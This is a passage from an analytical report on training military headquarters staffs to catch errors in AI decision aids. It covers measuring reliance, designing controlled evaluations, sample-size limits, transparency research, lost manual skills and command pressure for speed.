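Accepting a wrong recommendation therefore has to do more than three times as much harm as a needless override. This threshold depends on the exercise's high error rate of 25 percent. Suppose the tool is wrong only 5 percent of the time in service and the staff keeps its new habits. For every 100 recommendations, the staff will catch 2 more errors and reject 38 more sound recommendations, so accepting a wrong one would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless override. At an error rate of 1 percent, the threshold would be 99 times.

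For the convoy routes in the earlier example, the change would be a mistake even at the exercise's error rate. A wrong route wastes 40 minutes, and planning a replacement by hand might take 15, so L is less than three times K. For targets, most commanders would accept far more than 19 day-long delays to avoid bombing a school, unless a delay put their own troops at risk. Assessors should therefore score routes and targets separately, and ask the commander before the exercise how the two kinds of error compare.

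The best threshold depends on these payoffs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, so no single value of c is right for every task. A higher d′ is useful whatever the payoffs, because a more discerning staff can reduce both kinds of error. A commander who only wants the staff to be more suspicious can often achieve that much more easily, for example by requiring a second source for every target.

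### What other measures miss

The share of faults that a staff notices while it can still act is a better measure than its average time to notice. Timing matters because an error found after the aircraft have left may be too late to correct. But the average leaves out faults that the staff never notices, so missing a fault can lower it. Suppose one staff notices four faults after 5, 10, 20 and 45 minutes, for an average of 20 minutes. Another notices two of the four, after 5 and 10 minutes, for an average of 7.5 minutes.

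Counting the information people check shows whether they looked at the evidence but not how they interpreted it. The Berlin students who missed the contradiction had opened the right readings. Manzey and colleagues also describe people who notice the contradiction, understand it and trust the machine anyway. An observer can tell these cases apart only by asking. An officer who missed the contradiction needs practice in reading the evidence, while one who dismissed it needs to discuss when to believe the tool.

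The quality of the final decision is the most obvious and most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 16 studies that use it. But when the tool is usually right, staff can score well by accepting its recommendations blindly. In the worked example, a staff that accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 30 correct decisions out of 40, seven more than the trained staff. Final accuracy also counts a wrong fuel figure and a bombed clinic as equal mistakes.

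A correct final decision does not show whether the staff relied on the tool, since they may have reached the same conclusion without it. According to the review, researchers now usually record people's own answer before showing them the AI's. In a headquarters, the targeting officer could write down a choice before opening the tool's list. Doing this every time would slow the work and might make people think harder, so the organisers should do it for a small sample of decisions, including some where the tool is right.

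Mission outcome is an even less direct measure of the staff's judgement. A launcher may escape a sound plan because an aircraft breaks down, or a bad plan may work because the launcher's engine won't start and it can't leave. A single exercise has too few missions for such luck to average out.

Self-reported trust is easy to collect, but evaluators can easily misread it. In the West Point experiment described earlier, cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the civilians were more than twice as likely to follow wrong advice. Officers may also give the answer their commander wants to hear. A questionnaire can still help show where officers' stated trust differs from their behaviour, for example when an officer claims to distrust a tool but approves everything it proposes.

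Pausing the simulation gives a better view of what people know. Exercise control blanks the screens and asks each officer a few questions, such as where the nearest friendly unit is or how old the picture of the warehouse is. This reveals gaps in knowledge that nobody has mentioned. But it tests memory, and an officer who can't recall the date of a picture may know where to find it. Officers also learn from the question that dates matter. Exercise control should therefore mix in questions about unrelated matters, pause during fault-free periods too, and treat anything the staff discovers just after a pause as prompted by the questions.

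### A fair test of the training

Even a rise in d′ would not show that the planted failures caused the improvement. The staff might have improved because it spent three more days using the software, or its score might have risen because the second test was easier. To find out, the organisers need other staffs that spend the same time on the same missions without the planted failures.

| Stage | Staffs that train with failures | Comparison staffs |
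|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 recommendations, 10 of them wrong | The same test |
| Training | Three days with planted failures and reviews | Three days with the same missions, manual practice and reviews, a tool that works, and a warning that it can fail |
| One week later | 40 new recommendations, with 5 errors of a practised kind and 5 of a kind nobody practised | The same test |
| Four months later | Another 40, with the same mix of errors in new settings | The same test |

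Evaluators should assign staffs to the training and comparison groups at random. If commanders volunteer for the training, the training group may consist mostly of staffs that were already interested in checking their tools. Commanders in the comparison group will object less if their staffs get the full training after the last test.

The comparison staffs hear a warning because a warning is the cheap alternative to training with failures. They also need the manual practice so that the test can separate the benefit of experiencing failures from the benefit of knowing how to plan without the tool.

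Testing staff on a kind of error they haven't practised shows whether they learned something general. For example, they might practise spotting outdated target records, then be tested on both those and summaries that leave out a condition. The Berlin results suggest that staff could improve greatly on the records and hardly at all on the summaries. An average would hide this difference, so the assessor should report the two scores separately, using the same 30 sound recommendations to check for overcorrection.

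The late test is the hardest to arrange because people change jobs, and after four months a third of the staff may be new. The organisers should record who was there for the training, since a poor result could mean that people forgot or that they left. The cause matters even if a commander cares only that the headquarters can no longer catch the error, because refresher training would help with forgetting, while turnover calls for training new arrivals.

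Test versions can unintentionally differ in difficulty, so half the staffs in each group can take version A before training and version B afterwards, while the rest take them in the opposite order. The organisers can also prepare two versions of the late test and give each version to half the staffs in each group.

The people who score the staffs should not know which ones trained with failures. The record shows whether a staff overrode a recommendation, but scorers must judge whether it had a good reason, and a scorer who helped design the training may be generous to the staffs that received it. The scorers can work from transcripts after someone else has removed unit names, dates and any mention of the training. Two people should score a sample independently to show how often they agree. The organisers should also write down their main measure before the first test, because with eight measures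 to choose from, one will probably look better by luck.

### How little ten injects can prove

Suppose a staff catches all ten planted errors. If its true miss rate is m and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)¹⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A staff that catches all ten injects could therefore still miss up to 26 percent of such errors (the 95 percent upper bound). For the staff in the worked example, which caught eight out of ten, the same method gives an upper bound of about 51 percent. A staff would need to catch 59 injects in a row to lower the bound to 5 percent, and 299 in a row to lower it to 1 percent.

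No exercise can include 299 convincing failures, and 59 would teach the staff to distrust the tool. A unit can combine results from several exercises, but the total will measure its average performance over a period when people and software were changing. Short exercises built around single decisions, like the three-minute briefings suggested earlier, can supply more cases, but they can't show whether a staff would notice the same errors during a busy night.

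Decisions by the same staff are also not fully independent, because one alert sergeant may catch most of the errors. If twelve staffs each make 40 decisions, and the correlation between decisions within a staff is 0.1, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 480 decisions therefore provide about as much information as 98 independent ones.

The number of staffs is therefore the main limit on an evaluation. With six staffs in each group, comparing only the final scores would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for any kind of training. The average benefit of after-action reviews was 0.67 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 36 staffs in each group. Using scores from before training as well reduces the number needed, and several commands could pool their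 results if they used the same test. A division with two staffs to spare can still learn which errors its staffs miss, but it should not claim to have proved that the training works.

### What military studies have measured so far

No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how serving officers rely on an AI tool before and after training that includes system failures. The closest studies varied what participants saw or were asked, without training them first.

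The scoring in the West Point experiment is the closest to that described above, because Kahn and colleagues scored responses to both right and wrong advice. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, and usually received advice afterwards. On the five easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, while the public did so in 9.0 percent.

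Those percentages probably understate the problem. They come from 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of easier pictures shown with AI advice, right or wrong. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

The result for correct advice is harder to interpret. The researchers recorded "algorithm aversion" when people did not switch to the AI's correct answer, which happened in 44.4 percent of cadet trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. The paper describes these as cases where the AI contradicted the first answer, but judging by the count of 516, they seem to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Such agreement could explain most of the recorded aversion, since cadets got 77 percent of the practice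 pictures right. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The design did not cover omission errors.

Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work". The experiment can't show that, because it tested the cadets only once and had no comparison group of similar cadets who had missed the teaching. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. However, the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

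*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* describes a study in Australia in which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 trainee officers in August 2024 and another 27 in September. Each officer watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Labels like those an AI might produce correctly identified what the stranger was carrying, misidentified it or did not identify it. The labels had no significant effect on the first group. The researchers darkened and blurred the films for the second group, in case the first had relied on what they could see for themselves, but the labels had no significant effect on the second group either.

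The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when a stranger in uniform held a rifle and the label was wrong. The chance fell to 32 percent when the object was an oddly shaped camera.

The experiment was too small to show that labels don't matter. For the blurred films of the person with the rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, and even a gap that large was not statistically significant. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that it would be premature to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

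The Israeli experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) still have the largest sample. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that he and his colleagues measured aversion by comparing how readily people approved strikes when the information came from software and when it came from human intelligence officers. This shows which source people preferred, but approval rates alone can't show who judged better, because if a strike was a bad one, the people who hesitated over the software's information were right to hesitate.

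The study of the most senior officers, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), measured only opinions. It surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different features. The officers reported more trust in systems that were precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. They are much closer to commanding a headquarters than cadets are, but the survey did not include any wrong recommendations for them to accept or reject. A war college could test its students' judgement in an afternoon by giving them 40 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and recording which ones they override.

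## Where training is not enough

Suppose an air operations staff trains for three days with planted failures, and a week later still approves targets from outdated records. Another exercise will help only if the staff could have caught the error but lacked practice. The staff may instead have lacked access to the evidence or enough time to check it. The people who knew how to check may have left, or someone may have noticed the error and kept quiet because the commander wanted the target list by noon.

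Exercise control can often find out why a staff missed an error by giving a similar inject to a comparable staff and changing one condition. It can provide the evidence the first staff lacked, double the time, add two experienced planners or have the commander say that nobody will count targets that day. If the second staff catches the error, the changed condition probably mattered. The second staff may simply be better, though, so the organisers should repeat the comparison before asking for money or posts.

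### No evidence to find

Sometimes the tool holds the evidence but doesn't display it, as with the age of the reports behind the corps headquarters' target list. Training can teach officers to open every record and check the date, but showing the date on the list helps everyone who uses the tool, including new arrivals.

Transparent displays show what an automated system is doing and why. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, reports a review of 15 studies of such displays. Transparency reduced the harm when automation failed in 12 of the studies and increased it in none. Wickens asks whether transparency might offer this protection without a trade-off, since the other way to redesign a system, automating less of the work, gives up some of the benefit.

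Other reviews found more mixed benefits from transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. The results generally favoured transparency but varied with the task and the type of system. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which transparency reduced errors less than half as much when automation failed (an effect size of 0.44) as in routine work (1.02). Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, especially during failures, so a clear display can make a tool more persuasive as well as easier to check.

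Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 suitable experiments for *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* and concluded there was "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she combined ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. She also ran her own experiment, in which 24 students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine-learning aid, and found no benefit from showing the aid's reasoning.

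Wickens counted studies that showed less harm after a failure, while Rajabiyazdi estimated the average effect on task performance. Counting studies gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, so Wickens's 12 out of 15 does not show how much a new display would help. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked whether unfavourable results were missing from the published research. If they were, the true benefit could be smaller still.

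In Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, licensed nuclear crews worked in a full simulator of their plant. Transparency helped with automation that controlled individual components, but not with automation that carried out whole procedures. AI agents that plan and submit a supply request more closely resemble the second kind, which gives designers reason to be cautious about relying on transparency.

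In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did several tasks at once on a computer while automation took over some of the work when it predicted that they were overloaded. Displays that explained the automation raised the aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation. The researchers advise showing such information selectively or on demand. But in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues), letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. The first experiment had 73 students choose uncrewed vehicles for missions, so the finding may not hold for busy pilots.

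Similar experiments offer some guidance on what to display. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more information about the system led to faster, more accurate decisions, but a label showing the system's confidence did not improve accuracy. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, which is a reason not to remove the recommendations and leave officers with only the data. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only people who scored higher on a measure of attention became more accurate, so a display that helps a rested analyst may do little for a distracted one.

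A headquarters could therefore start by showing the date of the newest evidence and a link to the picture, rather than a confidence score or a page of reasoning. It should test this display in an exercise on a busy night before relying on it.

If the tool lacks the evidence, no display will help. The headquarters needs another source of information and a rule that someone must consult it before every strike, because no case will look suspicious enough to prompt a check. In the NORAD false alarm, separate radar data provided that other source.

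The second source has to be independent. Suppose 2 in every 100 target records are wrong, and a check against a separate source catches 90 percent of errors. That leaves 0.2 wrong records per 100. Now suppose half the errors come from an old database that the second source also uses. It will repeat all of those and catch 90 percent of the rest, leaving:

1 + (1 × 0.1) = 1.1 wrong records per 100

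Checking the tool's output against a second source will not catch an error if both rely on the same faulty image or report. Before making this check a rule, someone should trace both back to the original image or report. If no independent source exists, the commander has to limit what the staff may use the tool for, and the engineers need to test the tool.

### Too little time to check

If Maven allows a decision in three minutes, as the officer at African Lion said, a picture that takes ten minutes to build will reach the commander too late, no matter how much the staff practices.

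A staff also has a limited number of hours for checking. The number of people it needs on duty is:

people checking = targets per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. If each target takes ten minutes to check, keeping up with that pace would require seven people on duty at all times, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The 13,000 targets reported over the whole 38 days average about 14 an hour, which would require two or three people on duty. A large command could probably find enough people, but a headquarters with one imagery analyst can check only six targets an hour, however well it has trained.

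Those figures assume that staffs check each target just before the strike. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so they could have spread the checks over months. Each target's record could carry an expiry date, after which the tool keeps the target off strike lists until someone has looked at a recent picture. Records for buildings could stay valid longer than those for vehicles, though the use of a building can change too, as it did with the school at Minab.

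Software can do part of the checking, as Palantir's later additions to Maven show. Even a simple program can compare the dates of two images. Exercise control should make that program fail as well, because staff may stop checking dates themselves once they believe the software does it.

If a check can't finish before the deadline, the procedure has to specify what happens. For a fixed site, the default could be to wait. When a missile may be on its way, as the Patriot crew believed, commanders have to reduce the risk beforehand.

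Telling people to slow down is a poor substitute for giving them time. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on missions for uncrewed vehicles. The researchers told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take time and check the display carefully. This did not improve accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

### Losing the ability to work by hand

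Using a white card to take the tool away for a morning shows whether a headquarters can still do the work without it. Suppose the staff has to plan 40 routes, and a competent planner needs 15 minutes for each. That is ten hours of work, which four planners can finish in two and a half hours but would take one planner the whole day. The headquarters has too few planners if the routes are sound but late, and too little skill if they are wrong even when the planners have plenty of time. Observers should also record who does the work, because a staff of twelve may depend on one major who is about to retire.

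Wickens argues that the more of a job a machine does, the better the results are while it works and the worse they are when it fails. He bases this on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that he wrote with three colleagues. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to take over. Both the benefit and the loss were larger in experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also recommended or chose actions. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

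That last figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments behind this comparison appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory. One was the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students worked for five 40-minute periods. They controlled the life-support system by hand in the first and last periods and had an automated aid in between. The aid only diagnosed faults for one group, also listed the actions to take for a second, and carried out those actions for a third once the student agreed.

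Once the aid was removed, the students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen within its limits better than at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. All three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, so the students fell behind only in the part of the job that the aid had taken over completely. A list of recommended actions did no visible harm, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the trouble starts when a machine recommends what to do. The researchers call the evidence for the loss weak, and two hours with an aid is short compared with an officer's year of using one.

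Less automation did not protect the students from false advice either. Six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis followed it when it was false, as did seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions and five of the 14 whose aid acted for them. A headquarters that turns off a tool's recommendations but keeps its target labels could still strike the wrong building if a label is wrong.

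Researchers also dispute whether the trade-off applies to experts. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a nuclear plant simulator and found no trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the idea properly (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). A headquarters can't assume that experience will protect its planners, or that they have already lost the skill, so it has to test them.

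Regular practice without the tool is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and the Berlin result suggests concentrating on the tasks the tool now does from start to finish. A unit could begin with one morning a month and a fixed standard, such as 40 routes in three hours with no more than two errors. If the staff meets the standard twice in a row, the unit can wait two months before the next session, and if the staff fails, the unit can shorten the gap. Between sessions, one planner could make a few plans by hand each week before seeing the tool's versions. Comparing the two sets would keep up the skill and might reveal new faults in the tool.

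Practice won't make one planner do the work of four. When the AI tool is down, the commander can borrow planners from another headquarters or accept fewer missions. A headquarters that plans to cut posts because of AI should first run a day without the tool and with the smaller staff, while it can still reverse the decision.

### Superiors who want speed or agreement

A commander can unintentionally undo the training. Wickens notes that people use automation they don't trust when their workload is high or a supervisor requires it. An officer may leave an exercise with well-founded doubts about a tool and still approve the targets it lists, because the morning briefing shows how many targets each section has processed.

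The pressure for speed may grow as a war goes on. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that commanders work through their prepared targets in about two weeks and then demand more. Planners may have scrutinized these new targets much less than the ones they prepared in peacetime, so the demand for speed could be greatest when targets most need checking.

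This cause is hard to identify from behaviour alone. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a simple computer experiment in which a third of pilots kept using automation throughout a period when it was failing. People may do this because they haven't noticed the failure, or because working without the automation is harder. In a headquarters, they may also be doing what the boss wants.

The organisers can test whether pressure for numbers changes how staffs work by running two similar work periods. In one, the officer playing the higher headquarters asks every half hour how many targets are ready. In the other, the same officer asks which targets the staff trusts least. Half the staffs should do the periods in the opposite order. If staffs request far fewer pictures when asked for numbers, the people who ask for numbers have to change their questions.

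A commander could ask for a count of rejected targets, with reasons, alongside the count of approved ones. Nobody should rate officers by how often they agree with the tool, because the easiest way to score well would be to accept its advice without reading it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) propose keeping records of command decisions, assigning people to challenge those decisions, and having a way to work without the software. Their essay gives no test results for these proposals. Records could make things worse if reviewers checked them only after an officer had rejected good advice, since officers would learn that agreement is safer. Reviewers should therefore sample both acceptances and rejections.

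Some experimental evidence favours letting people choose when to use automation. In a study by Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators relied on automation more appropriately when they chose whether to hand over a task than when the system took it over. A system that takes over a task is different from a colonel who insists that people use a tool, but a rule that every target must go through the tool removes the same choice.

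### Training while the tools stay as they are

These remedies all take time, and a staff that goes to war next month will have to use its current tools. The developers may not know where those tools fail when that staff uses them. A company official told Defense One that Anthropic had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists and did not know how the military was using its tools. The former military official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site helping users.

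An exercise lets a unit find some of these faults before they kill anyone. It can also give engineers and senior commanders a log of the pictures that arrived too late. Until the faults are fixed, the staff can use a workaround, such as dating the target slides.

Wickens's remedies include practice with a first failure, less automation, and transparency, which for him includes teaching people how a system could fail. First-failure training might reduce the losses after a breakdown, but none of the 18 experiments in his meta-analysis used it, so they can't show by how much. If training cannot prevent automation bias, as the review said, that is a reason to fix the system as well as train the staff.

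Some trainers will object that practicing failures takes time from learning to use the tool well, and they have a point when courses are as short as the Army's on Maven. An officer who sets the wrong map filter can miss more launchers than the software does. Short also found that people tend to rely too little on highly reliable automation, and cites experiments in which people using such automation did worse than it would have done alone. A course that spends too much time on failures could make this worse.

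The exercise log can help organisers decide how to divide the time between normal use and planted faults. If a staff makes twelve mistakes and nine come from wrong settings, its next session should cover normal use. Trainees should be able to complete a routine task unaided before organisers plant any faults, because otherwise nobody will know whether the software or the user caused a mistake. Organisers can then add one outdated record to twenty sound ones. This takes little extra time, and trainees still practise using the tool, which includes learning when its output is unreliable.

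The organisers can use the following table after the review, once they have checked the log and spoken privately to the people involved. Several causes may apply at once.

| Observed in the exercise | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The staff spots the error as soon as exercise control hands over the evidence | The evidence exists, but the staff can't easily see it | Put its date and source on the screen, and test the display on a busy staff |
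| Experienced testers can't find the error with everything the headquarters receives | There is no evidence to find | Require an independent source, limit the tool's use and inform the engineers |
| The staff begins the right check, but the deadline passes | The check takes longer than the decision allows | Check earlier, add people or approve fewer targets |
| Plans made by hand are sound but late | Too few people can do the work | Add or borrow planners, or accept a slower pace |
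| Plans made by hand are wrong even with plenty of time | People have lost the skill or never had it | Teach the manual method and practise it regularly without the tool |
| Someone notices and keeps quiet, or checks become rarer when superiors ask for numbers | Superiors reward speed or agreement | Change what they ask for, and review acceptances as well as rejections |
| The staff makes mistakes while the tool is working properly | People don't know how to use it | Teach normal use before planting more failures |
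| The staff has the evidence, time, people and support it needs, and still misses the error | It lacks practice with this kind of failure | Train again with the same kind of failure in a new setting |
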